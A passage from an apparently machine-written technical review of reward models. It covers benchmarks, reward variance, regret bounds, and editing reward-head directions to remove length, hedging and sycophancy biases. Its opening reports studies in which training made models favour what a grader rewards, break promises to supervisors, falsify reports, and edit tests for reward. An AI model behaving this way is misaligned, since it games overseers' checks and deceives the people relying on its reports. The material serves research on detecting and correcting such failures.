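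Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If the first copy writes the grader's favourite style at rate r₁ and the second copy writes that same style at rate r₂, the effect is

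log(r₁ / (1 − r₁)) − log(r₂ / (1 − r₂))

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. Some of the documents had OpenAI's leadership or European Union law in place of users.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three. The effect of documents that set two of those three against each other changed comparatively little during training, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better. The trend was clear on short Python problems but mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

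A second test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though using it would let the model finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Effect (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
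| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task didn't make it less honest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, even though leadership wanted the task finished in the same documents. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify a report.

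They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where editing the tests earned a reward. Both shifted further towards the grader's preferences than the original models did. On one measure of coding style, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader rewards. But the documents described an automated code grader, so it isn't evidence about whether a reward-head direction tracks quality. If the same tendency develops in a policy trained on a learned score, the policy might find the reward model's errors sooner than by trial and error. Nobody has used the method to test this. The o3 results also come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and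 this interpretation assumes that fine-tuning on invented documents changed the models' beliefs without otherwise changing their behaviour.

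## Does a high benchmark score show that a reward model is safe to optimise?

Measuring overoptimisation directly takes a lot of work, because it requires training a policy and judging its answers along the way. Developers often choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy on a public benchmark instead. A very low score is a good reason to reject a reward model. A high score predicts good results from best-of-N sampling fairly well, but it predicts the results of reinforcement learning much less reliably.

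### What the benchmarks measure

*RewardBench* was one of the first benchmarks for reward models. It has nearly 3,000 prompts about chat, safety and reasoning, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. In many pairs, the rejected answer has a small but checkable fault, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Random guessing would score 50%. Scores soon came close to the maximum, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists a 70-billion-parameter model from INF Tech at 95.0.

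Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder version, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. A reward model usually has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. INF Tech's model falls to 76.5. Part of the drop comes from the format, because a reward model that scores the correct answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, scores it above all three only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time.

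Results in five of the six categories depend only on which answer scores highest. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It also tests whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of the benchmark agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they trained themselves. They take this as a sign that those developers may have tuned their models to the original benchmark, which would be an example of Goodhart's law affecting the benchmark itself.

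*RM-Bench* (2024) tries to separate content from style. Each prompt has a correct answer and one with a subtle error, and both are written in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives a 3×3 grid of comparisons per prompt (*RM-OPD*, 2026). The two answers have the same style in "normal" comparisons, while the more elaborate answer is the correct one in "easy" comparisons and the wrong one in "hard" comparisons. The table combines RM-Bench scores from *Patterning in Practice* (2026) with published RewardBench 2 scores.

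| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 67.6 | 75.3 |
| InternLM2 20B | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 56.3 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 | 78.2 |

Skywork's Gemma-based model beats InternLM2 by 19 points on RewardBench 2, but it does worse than guessing when the wrong answer is better presented. A developer choosing between the two models would pick a different one depending on which benchmark they used.

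Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores highest among the scalar models compared in *Skill-RM* (2026), with 84.1 on RewardBench 2 and 92.8 on RM-Bench. Fein and colleagues found biases related to length and hedging in this model and four others, and a developer could not tell that from either benchmark score.

### How well accuracy predicts the result

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling. An 8-billion-parameter policy from the Tulu 3 family wrote 16 answers to each question on mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following, and each reward model picked one. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers the models picked. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak policy because stronger ones gave so many correct answers that the choice of reward model made little difference. The benchmark may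 therefore be less informative for stronger policies.

Next, they trained the same policy against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows five of the 17 reward models. Its last two columns come from different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

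| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama Instruct | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on the policy's own starting model | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same base, trained on different prompts | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Same base, high learning rate, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same base, trained on flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among answers, but training on it barely improved the policy. Training on another reward model, which scored 23 points lower, produced one of the best policies.

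Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the trained policy's score is 0.72, but it is −0.72 without the three poor models that the researchers trained on flipped labels. Among the nine good reward models that matched the policy, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the trained policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

A reward model matches the policy if it started from the same model family and trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Llama Instruct and Tulu 3 both descend from the same Llama base model, so even a difference in later training was enough to spoil the result. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

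They don't establish why the match matters. They found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model's family, which could be part of the reason. Differences in score scale could also matter, because the main runs all used the same KL penalty, but the gap remained when they tried a weaker penalty.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a more uniform experiment in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each one served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 combinations. For each combination, they computed the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved:

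(gold reward after optimising the proxy − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward after optimising the gold model − gold reward at the start)

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different results.

If the errors were independent normal noise, accuracy would be all a developer needed to know. With normally distributed quality, the share of any gain in score that is real would be

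cos²( π · (1 − accuracy) )

where accuracy is measured on random pairs of the policy's answers. An accuracy of 75% would mean that half of the gain is real, and 65% would mean about 21%. Wen and colleagues computed this curve numerically and found best-of-N results well away from it. With one of the gold models, gold reward fell noticeably under nearly all the proxies, which independent normal noise can't cause. Their reward models differed only in random label flips, so the link could be weaker still among models with different systematic biases.

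Accuracy is also a poor predictor of policy quality when the reward models being compared have similar accuracies. *R-Align* (2026) compared generative reward models with accuracies between 73% and 76% on one benchmark, and found a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy and the quality of the trained policies. A stricter score, which also checked the reward model's stated reasons, had a correlation of 0.95. This check can't be used on a scalar reward model, because it gives no reasons.

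### Accurate scores that barely vary

Ranking accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. This doesn't matter for best-of-N, which uses only their order. In reinforcement learning, however, an answer that scores barely above average gets barely any encouragement. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) develop this point in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

Suppose a policy writes a good, a fair and a poor answer equally often, with qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0, so its average quality starts at 0.50. One reward model ranks them correctly but gives them nearly the same score, because it uses most of its range to penalise gibberish that this policy never writes. A second spaces its scores widely but ranks the poor answer above the fair one. The table shows the average quality after best-of-2, and after reinforcement learning reaches the best trade-off between score and a KL penalty with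 β = 0.1.

| Scores for good, fair, poor | Pairs ranked correctly | Quality, best-of-2 | Quality, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 1, 0, 0.1 | 2 of 3 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The accurate model is better for best-of-2 but much worse for reinforcement learning. It scores the good answer only 0.02 above the poor one, so training makes the good answer only e^(0.02/0.1) ≈ 1.2 times as likely as the poor one before the penalty outweighs any further gain. Multiplying the model's scores by 50 would fix this, but a developer would have to look at the scores of this policy's answers to know that.

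Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's answers to the same prompt. They proved that the time training takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds for gold reward as well as proxy reward, however accurate the reward model is. The better of two reward models can also depend on the policy, because a reward model's scores may vary widely across one policy's answers and hardly at all across another's. This has been proved for simplified policies with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

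In their main experiment, ArmoRM served as the gold model and labelled the preference data. They trained five reward models, varying how many training prompts had answers from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Prompts with the policy's own answers | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.640 | 0.616 | 0.587 |
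| Accuracy on other models' answers | 0.630 | 0.732 | 0.758 | 0.754 | 0.762 |
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 |

The last of the five reward models would rank first on a benchmark made of other models' answers, but it was the least accurate on the answers it would have to score in training. Razin and colleagues report that training with reward models like this worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

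They added a sixth reward model that ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. Across the six models, the gain in gold reward after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation probably comes from the sixth model, because accuracy and variance rise together in the other five. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

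High variance alone doesn't make a reward model good. In a second experiment with public reward models, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had the highest variance and produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for gold reward to rise as much. High variance also helps mainly by speeding up training. In the main experiment, training on some proxies beat training on ArmoRM itself for the first couple of passes, but with longer training on a proxy, gold reward levels off sooner and may fall.

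### Low average error, high regret

Low variance can make training ineffective. A worse outcome is that training raises the score but lowers quality, which can happen even when the reward model's average error is very small. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows this. Regret is the quality lost by optimising the learned score instead of the true one.

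A reward model can have a low average error and still badly misjudge a rare answer. Let ε be the average absolute difference between score and quality over the answers in the data. If one answer has probability p in the data, its error can be as large as ε/p. With ε = 0.01 and a scale from 0 to 1, a worthless answer that makes up 1% of the data could get a perfect score. A policy optimised without limit might then produce only that answer, which gives the largest possible regret. The same failure is possible with a smaller ε if the worthless answer is rarer.

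Low error does guarantee low regret if the data cover every possible answer well enough. If each one has a probability of at least p_min, no error exceeds ε/p_min, so

regret ≤ 2ε / p_min

The factor of 2 accounts for the score being possibly too low for the best answer and too high for the one the policy selects. This guarantee is nearly useless for language models because they can write so many different answers that p_min is practically zero, and no realistic ε would be small enough.

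A more practical condition limits how far the policy can move. If the optimised policy writes no answer more than C times as often as it appears in the data, the average error on its answers is at most Cε. Best-of-N meets this condition with C = N when the test data come from the policy it samples from, because it can only choose an answer that is among the N drawn. Its regret is at most 2Nε compared with a perfect judge choosing from the same answers, which is 0.08 for best-of-4 with ε = 0.01.

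This helps explain why accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N better than those of reinforcement learning, which has no such cap. A KL penalty limits the average logarithm of the ratio, not the ratio itself. In the earlier flattery example, flattering answers became about 800 times as common despite the penalty, and quality fell.

### The case for benchmarks

More accurate reward models have produced better policies in some controlled comparisons. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO against four reward models of about the same size, keeping all other settings fixed. They measured the reward models' accuracy on a version of Anthropic's preference data that they had cleaned with GPT-4. Human judges compared each policy's answers with the preferred answers in that dataset.

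| Reward model | Accuracy, cleaned data (%) | RewardBench (%) | Policy wins (%) | Policy loses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver 7B | 46.3 | 59.2 | 51 | 25 |
| Ziya 7B | 70.2 | 66.0 | 58 | 22 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 72.0 | 64.0 | 80 | 8 |
| Starling 7B | 78.2 | 74.7 | 80 | 2 |

The policies rank in the same order as their reward models' accuracy on the cleaned data. RewardBench also identifies the best and worst reward models, but it ranks Ziya above Pythia, even though Pythia's policy was much better. The cleaned data had an advantage because it resembled the prompts on which the judges compared the policies. With only four reward models, this is modest evidence that accuracy helps, and it doesn't show that the policies would keep improving under heavier optimisation. Liu and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law limits their conclusion.

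A smaller comparison suggests that developers should consult several benchmarks. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, trained the same policy separately against three reward models. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, rose from 59.4 to 71.5 with ArmoRM, 73.6 with FsfairX and 74.8 with the researchers' own model. The reward models' averages over six tests followed the same order, at 62.3, 64.3 and 66.2. On RewardBench 2 alone, ArmoRM came first, although the policy trained against it improved least. This evidence is only suggestive, because two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

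### Tests that are closer to training

Evidence is mixed on whether testing a reward model on answers from the policy it will train better predicts how well optimisation will go. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's answers with the policy's own, the rank correlation between accuracy and PPO results rose from 0.61 to 0.65, a difference within the margin of error. For best-of-N, it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. This seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' results. A likely reason is that Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in random label noise, which should affect all kinds of answers similarly, whereas Razin and colleagues trained theirs on different kinds of answers, so the source of the test answers mattered more.

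The quality of the test answers made a clearer difference. Accuracy best predicted PPO results when the preferred answers came from near the top of the gold ranking and the rejected ones from the middle. It best predicted best-of-N results when the preferred answers came from the middle and the rejected ones from lower down. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further than best-of-N does, so the reward model needs to still be able to tell good answers from very good ones. Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with PPO results slightly, from 0.64 to as much as 0.69.

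A developer can measure reward variance without labels by having the policy write several answers to each training prompt and checking how much their scores vary. This would identify a reward model whose scores are too close together, but it wouldn't show whether the highest scores belong to good answers.

To find that out, a developer can draw many answers per prompt and have people check the highest-scoring ones. In the flattery example, flattering answers make up only 0.1% of the original policy's output, so a random sample of 100 would probably contain none. But they have the highest scores, so best-of-1,000 sampling would select one about 63% of the time. People who checked the selected answers for ten prompts would find about six flattering ones on average, though they would have to recognise flattery as a fault and not prefer it themselves.

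When a program can grade the answers, developers can make the same check without human judges by plotting answer quality against N, the number of answers the reward model chooses from. Wang and colleagues did this on five tests with N up to 32, and for some reward models the accuracy of the chosen answers levelled off or fell as N grew. Best-of-32 is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of only about 2.5, so accuracy that is still rising at N = 32 doesn't show that long reinforcement learning is safe. Developers need to repeat the check during training because the policy's answers change.

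## Can the direction be corrected?

A developer who finds that a reward model overrates some trait can change the reward-head direction w without changing the rest of the network. Such edits take little compute and often remove much of the targeted bias on held-out pairs. There is much less evidence that training on the edited score produces a better policy. Developers can also train the reward model differently, combine several reward models, or update the reward model while the policy learns.

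### Removing a direction from the score

Let p be a vector of length 1 that represents an unwanted trait, such as length. One way to stop the trait from affecting the score is to subtract p(p·h), the part of the hidden state that lies along p, before the head reads it. Another is to subtract the part of w that lies along p, once, and leave the hidden states as they are. Both give the same score:

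w·(h − p(p·h)) = w·h − (w·p)(p·h) = (w − p(p·w))·h

In the earlier three-entry example, w was (2, −1, 0.5), and answer A scored 1.2 to answer B's 0.4. Suppose the first entry of the hidden state measures length, so p = (1, 0, 0). Removing p from w leaves (0, −1, 0.5). The scores become 0.2 and −0.2, so A still wins, but by 0.4 instead of 0.8.

Two methods from 2026 both perform this operation. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues edit the hidden states, while *HARVE* edits w. The methods also differ in how they choose p and how much they subtract.

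The identity also shows that any model edited this way still applies a single direction to the same hidden states, so it can't separate two answers with the same hidden state. By Skalse and colleagues' argument, a policy can still exploit the edited model unless that model ranks policies exactly as true quality does. If quality has a component along p, the edit removes that component too.

### Directions from contrasting texts

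Fein and colleagues computed a length direction, p, by averaging the hidden states of verbose correct solutions, subtracting the average for concise correct solutions to the same problems, and scaling the result to a unit vector. Removing p gives the two groups the same average score, because their average hidden states differ only along p. This is guaranteed only for the texts used to compute p. The table shows the effect on other questions of removing the length direction (first two rows) and a hedging direction (third row).

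| | DeBERTa | Skywork Qwen 0.6B | Skywork Qwen 8B | AllenAI Llama 8B | Skywork Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, concise correct solution (%) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 79.3 → 78.9 | 84.9 → 84.5 | 81.2 → 81.9 | 75.2 → 75.3 |
| Accuracy, verbose correct solution (%) | 83.7 → 46.6 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | 9.4 → −3.6 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 |

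The edit corrected both DeBERTa's preference for long answers and the newer models' preference for short ones. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about chance in both rows because it had been choosing answers by length.

The hedging edit has a drawback that isn't shown in the table. Before the edit, whenever Skywork's larger Qwen-based model answered a mathematics question correctly, it scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one. After the edit, it did so only 73.6% of the time, although Fein and colleagues consider the plain answer better. The benefit was that it scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones 65.8% of the time, up from 3.3%.

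The length direction came from school mathematics, but it also worked on the varied prompts of RewardBench 2. DeBERTa's correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In the newer models the correlation rose slightly, for example from 0.267 to 0.305 in Skywork's Llama-based model, which is expected if the edit removes a penalty on length. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points, within the 5-point loss that Fein and colleagues consider acceptable.

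They also used the edited models to choose among 64 answers to each of 807 mathematics questions. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points, or about two questions. Those four had almost no length bias among answers to the same question before the edit, so there was little to correct.

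On open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues used a length-adjusted win rate to compare the answers each edited model chose with those the original chose. Four edited models won between 51.5% and 54.4% of the time, but AllenAI's won only 46.2%. For this test, they built the direction from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt without holding quality fixed, so the edit may have removed some of what made the longer answers better.

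### Why agreement is harder to remove

Removing a direction for agreement with the user worked badly. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, AllenAI's model had accepted wrong suggestions on 50.0% of the questions it could answer by itself, and the edit lowered this to 36.2%. But the edit also lowered how often correct suggestions helped on questions the model had got wrong by itself, from 82.6% to 37.2%. On the mathematics questions, the edit raised agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7% and lowered helpful agreement from 96.3% to 27.6%.

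The trade-off arises when agreeing with a user moves the hidden state by the same amount along p whether the user is right or wrong. Agreement then adds the same bonus in both cases, and any change to w changes both bonuses equally. To reward agreement only when the user is right, the head needs a feature that represents that case, and the network must compute it before the last layer.

Fein and colleagues tested whether the hidden states contain such a feature by training linear classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of agreement. A classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77 across the five models. Classifiers that distinguished long answers from short ones had an AUC of at least 0.996 in the four newer models. A better agreement direction therefore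 probably wouldn't solve the problem, and developers would have to change the hidden states.

### Directions from pairs that fooled the model

In *HARVE*, Liu and colleagues build p from the reward model's own mistakes on their legal pairs, each of which has a good ("gold") answer and a copy with a planted flaw. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the three or four types of flaw on which the reward model does worst in the training pairs.
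2. For each type, keep only the pairs that fooled the model, meaning that it scored the flawed answer higher.
3. Average the flawed answer's hidden state minus the gold answer's over those pairs, and scale the result to length 1.
4. Replace w with w − αPw, where P projects onto the space that these directions span.

With a single direction and α = 1, this reduces to the identity above. When several directions overlap, subtracting them one at a time would remove their shared part more than once, and the projection avoids this.

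An edit of strength α multiplies the part of w in the flaw space by (1 − α). At α = 1 that space no longer affects the score, and above 1 its effect is reversed. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each reward model, and all eight values were above 1. With α = 2.5, RM-Mistral's edited head penalises the flaw directions 1.5 times as strongly as it used to reward them. The table shows how often each model preferred the gold answer before and after the edit.

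| Reward model | α | Targeted flaws (%) | Other flaws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 |
| GRM Llama 3.2 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 |
| FsfairX Llama 3 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 |
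| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 |

The average gain from these figures is 24.0 points on the targeted flaws and 1.0 on the other flaws. The paper's text reports 21.1 points for the targeted flaws and states that all eight models improved on the other flaws, but its table shows that three got worse on them.

The gain on targeted flaws is large for so little data. Each type of flaw had about 20 training pairs, and the method discards those that the model already ranked correctly. Before editing, GRM scored the gold answer higher in 15 of the 70 test pairs with stripped caveats, and the paper's category totals imply that the edited version did so in at least 48.

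Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned each reward model on the same legal pairs mixed with five times as many ordinary ones. This gained only 7.4 points on the targeted flaws, but it gained 2.2 points on the others and made none of the eight models worse on them. Editing is therefore more effective for correcting a known flaw, but fine-tuning carried less risk of making other flaws worse.

GPT-5-mini wrote all the flawed legal answers, so the directions might partly represent its style. The benchmark's other pairs, which come from an older dataset, provide a check. Across the eight models, the edit gained 5.7 points on off-topic answers but lost 1.1 on answers that hide faults behind polished writing. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose by 5.3 points on average, or by 3.1 without RM-Mistral, which gained 20.7. However, Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench results when they chose α, so RM-Bench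 isn't an independent test.

### Alignment that the selection builds in

Liu and colleagues report that keeping only the pairs in which the model scored the flawed response above the gold one raised the average cosine between w and the flaw directions from −0.05 to 0.24. They take this as a sign that these pairs better isolate what the model rewards. But the model scores the flawed response higher exactly when w·(h_flawed − h_gold) is positive, so the average of these differences over the kept pairs must also have a positive product with w, even if the differences are pure noise.

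Selection alone could also produce a cosine of the reported size. Suppose the differences are random and spread evenly over 100 directions, one of which is w. Among pairs selected for a positive component along w, that component averages 0.80 standard deviations. Averaging ten such pairs leaves noise with a length of about √(99/10) ≈ 3.1 in the other directions, so the expected cosine is about 0.8/3.25 ≈ 0.25. The evidence that the directions capture something useful comes from the results on held-out pairs.

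Another analysis splits each flaw direction into a part shared with a general style direction and a remainder. Removing the style direction lowered accuracy on targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, removing the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole flaw direction raised it by 16.7. Liu and colleagues conclude that the flaws come from directions that interact. But a linear head only adds up contributions, so they can't interact there. A simpler explanation is that accuracy changes only when a ranking flips. If a flawed answer leads by 3 points of reward and each partial edit reduces that lead by 2, it takes both edits to correct the ranking.

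Liu and colleagues didn't use their edited models to select answers or train a policy, and Fein and colleagues tested nothing stronger than best-of-64 selection. Neither study shows how well an edited score holds up under reinforcement learning.

### Removing a correlation

Some of the same researchers went further in *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026). They measure a trait with a number z for each answer and compute C, the covariance between z and each entry of the hidden state. They then subtract λ times w's component along C:

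w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C

This also removes a direction, with p = C/‖C‖. At λ = 1, the covariance between the edited score and the trait is w′·C = 0, so the two are uncorrelated on the data that defined C. A smaller λ leaves part of the correlation, and a larger one reverses its sign. If z is a label, 1 for verbose answers and 0 for concise ones, C points along the difference between the two group averages, which is the direction Fein and colleagues use for p.

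Removing the direction that reads the trait from the hidden state can fail completely as a correction. Suppose the hidden state has two independent entries with variances of 100 and 1, the score is their sum, and length is the first minus the second. The score's weights (1, 1) are at right angles to the length weights (1, −1), so removing the length weights' direction from the score's weights changes nothing. Yet the score and length have a correlation of 99/101 ≈ 0.98, because both depend mostly on the first entry. The covariance of the hidden state with length is C = (100, −1), and removing that direction instead leaves weights of about (0.01, 1.01), which give a score uncorrelated with length.

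The researchers saw a similar difference in practice. They measured traits with a sparse autoencoder trained to track seven of them, including length, confidence and sycophancy. Removing the covariance direction for a trait raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 6.0 to 15.7 points, compared with only 0.4 to 0.6 points for removing the autoencoder's own direction.

In the two-axis example, the edit also discards almost everything on axis 1, so if completeness lies on that axis too, the score loses it along with length. To limit this loss, Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points. For each new dataset, they then pick the traits that most affect the scores there, a step that doesn't require preference labels.

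With up to four edits combined, average accuracy over five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. A weakness of the first two tests is that a reward model would do well on both simply by penalising long, formatted answers. In every hard pair on RM-Bench, the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and Arena-StyleConflict keeps only pairs in which people preferred an answer that was much shorter and had no more formatting.

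### How a hard test can mislead

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested length corrections on all three parts of RM-Bench. The table shows their results for the FsfairX reward model.

| Correction | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
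| Estimated effect of length subtracted | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Neurons set to their medians | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Subtracting the estimated effect of length raised accuracy on hard pairs by 30 points and lowered it on easy pairs by 29. The correction replaced a preference for elaborate answers with one for plain answers, so measuring only the hard pairs would make it look much more successful than it was.

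The last row shows Shinoda and colleagues' own method. They find neurons whose activity correlates with one of five style features, such as length or exclamation marks, and set each neuron's activity to its median. Most of these neurons are in early layers, so later layers process the altered signal and the identity for w doesn't apply. The edit covered less than 2% of neurons and barely changed accuracy on any part of the benchmark.

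The neuron edit had a clearer effect on trained policies. Shinoda and colleagues had two reward models label pairs of answers, then trained two policies on the labelled pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the preferred answers without a reinforcement learning loop. With the edit, length-adjusted win rates rose by 0.4 to 4.4 points in all four combinations of reward model and policy, and ordinary win rates rose in three. The fixed penalty per character raised length-adjusted win rates more, by 2.8 to 7.0 points, but lowered ordinary win rates by 2.9 to 7.3 points. These policies learned from a fixed set of answers, so they could not search for new ways to exploit the edited score.

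*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suppresses sparse autoencoder features related to style. This raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models, while overall performance held steady. If it didn't change at all, accuracy on the easy and normal pairs must have fallen by a combined total of about 7 points.

### An edited head in reinforcement learning

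*BiasReducer* tests editing w more directly. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt. The reward model was RM-Mistral, with its original head for one policy and an edited head for the other. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the policies' answers.

| Policy | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Needless verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
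|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original head | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited head | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original head | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited head | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both policies became wordier and more sycophantic when trained with the original head. The edited head prevented most or all of this without lowering quality, and the Qwen policy's quality improved. This is the best evidence that correcting w can help under reinforcement learning. However, editing helped RM-Mistral more than the other four reward models on all but one benchmark, so the others might benefit less. The table also shows each policy only before and after training, so it can't show whether the edit delays the point at which quality starts to fall.

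### Training the reward model differently

Training can change the hidden states as well as w, so it could in principle fix problems that no edit to the head can. ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues, trains two heads on the same hidden state so that one captures the part of the reward that correlates with length. Developers then discard that head. This resembles removing a length direction, except that training can also change the hidden states to separate length more cleanly. Both methods may discard useful content that correlates with length, and both correct only the trait that the developer chose.

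Data augmentation adds training pairs designed to break a misleading pattern. In RRM, a method by Tianqi Liu and colleagues, some of the new pairs match an answer to the prompt against an answer to a different prompt, so good style alone isn't enough to win. When the *BiasReducer* team fine-tuned their five reward models this way, average accuracy on the three bias benchmarks rose by 4.2 to 4.8 points, compared with 6.9 to 18.0 for their own edits. One model, a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2, lost 1.8 points on Arena-StyleConflict. RRM is meant for training a reward model from the start, so these results from fine-tuning finished models may understate its benefit.

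*RewardExplainer* (2026) targets biases more directly. It uses a language model to find traits that seem unrelated to quality, rewrites the rejected answer in each pair to show one of them, and fine-tunes the reward model on the new pairs. This risks overcorrection because, when a trait appears only in rejected answers, penalising it more always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss. Training can therefore push the model past indifference to the trait and into penalising it. Fein and colleagues suspect that similar efforts led newer reward models to penalise long answers. Adding pairs in which the better answer has the trait would counteract this, because penalising the trait would raise the loss on those pairs.

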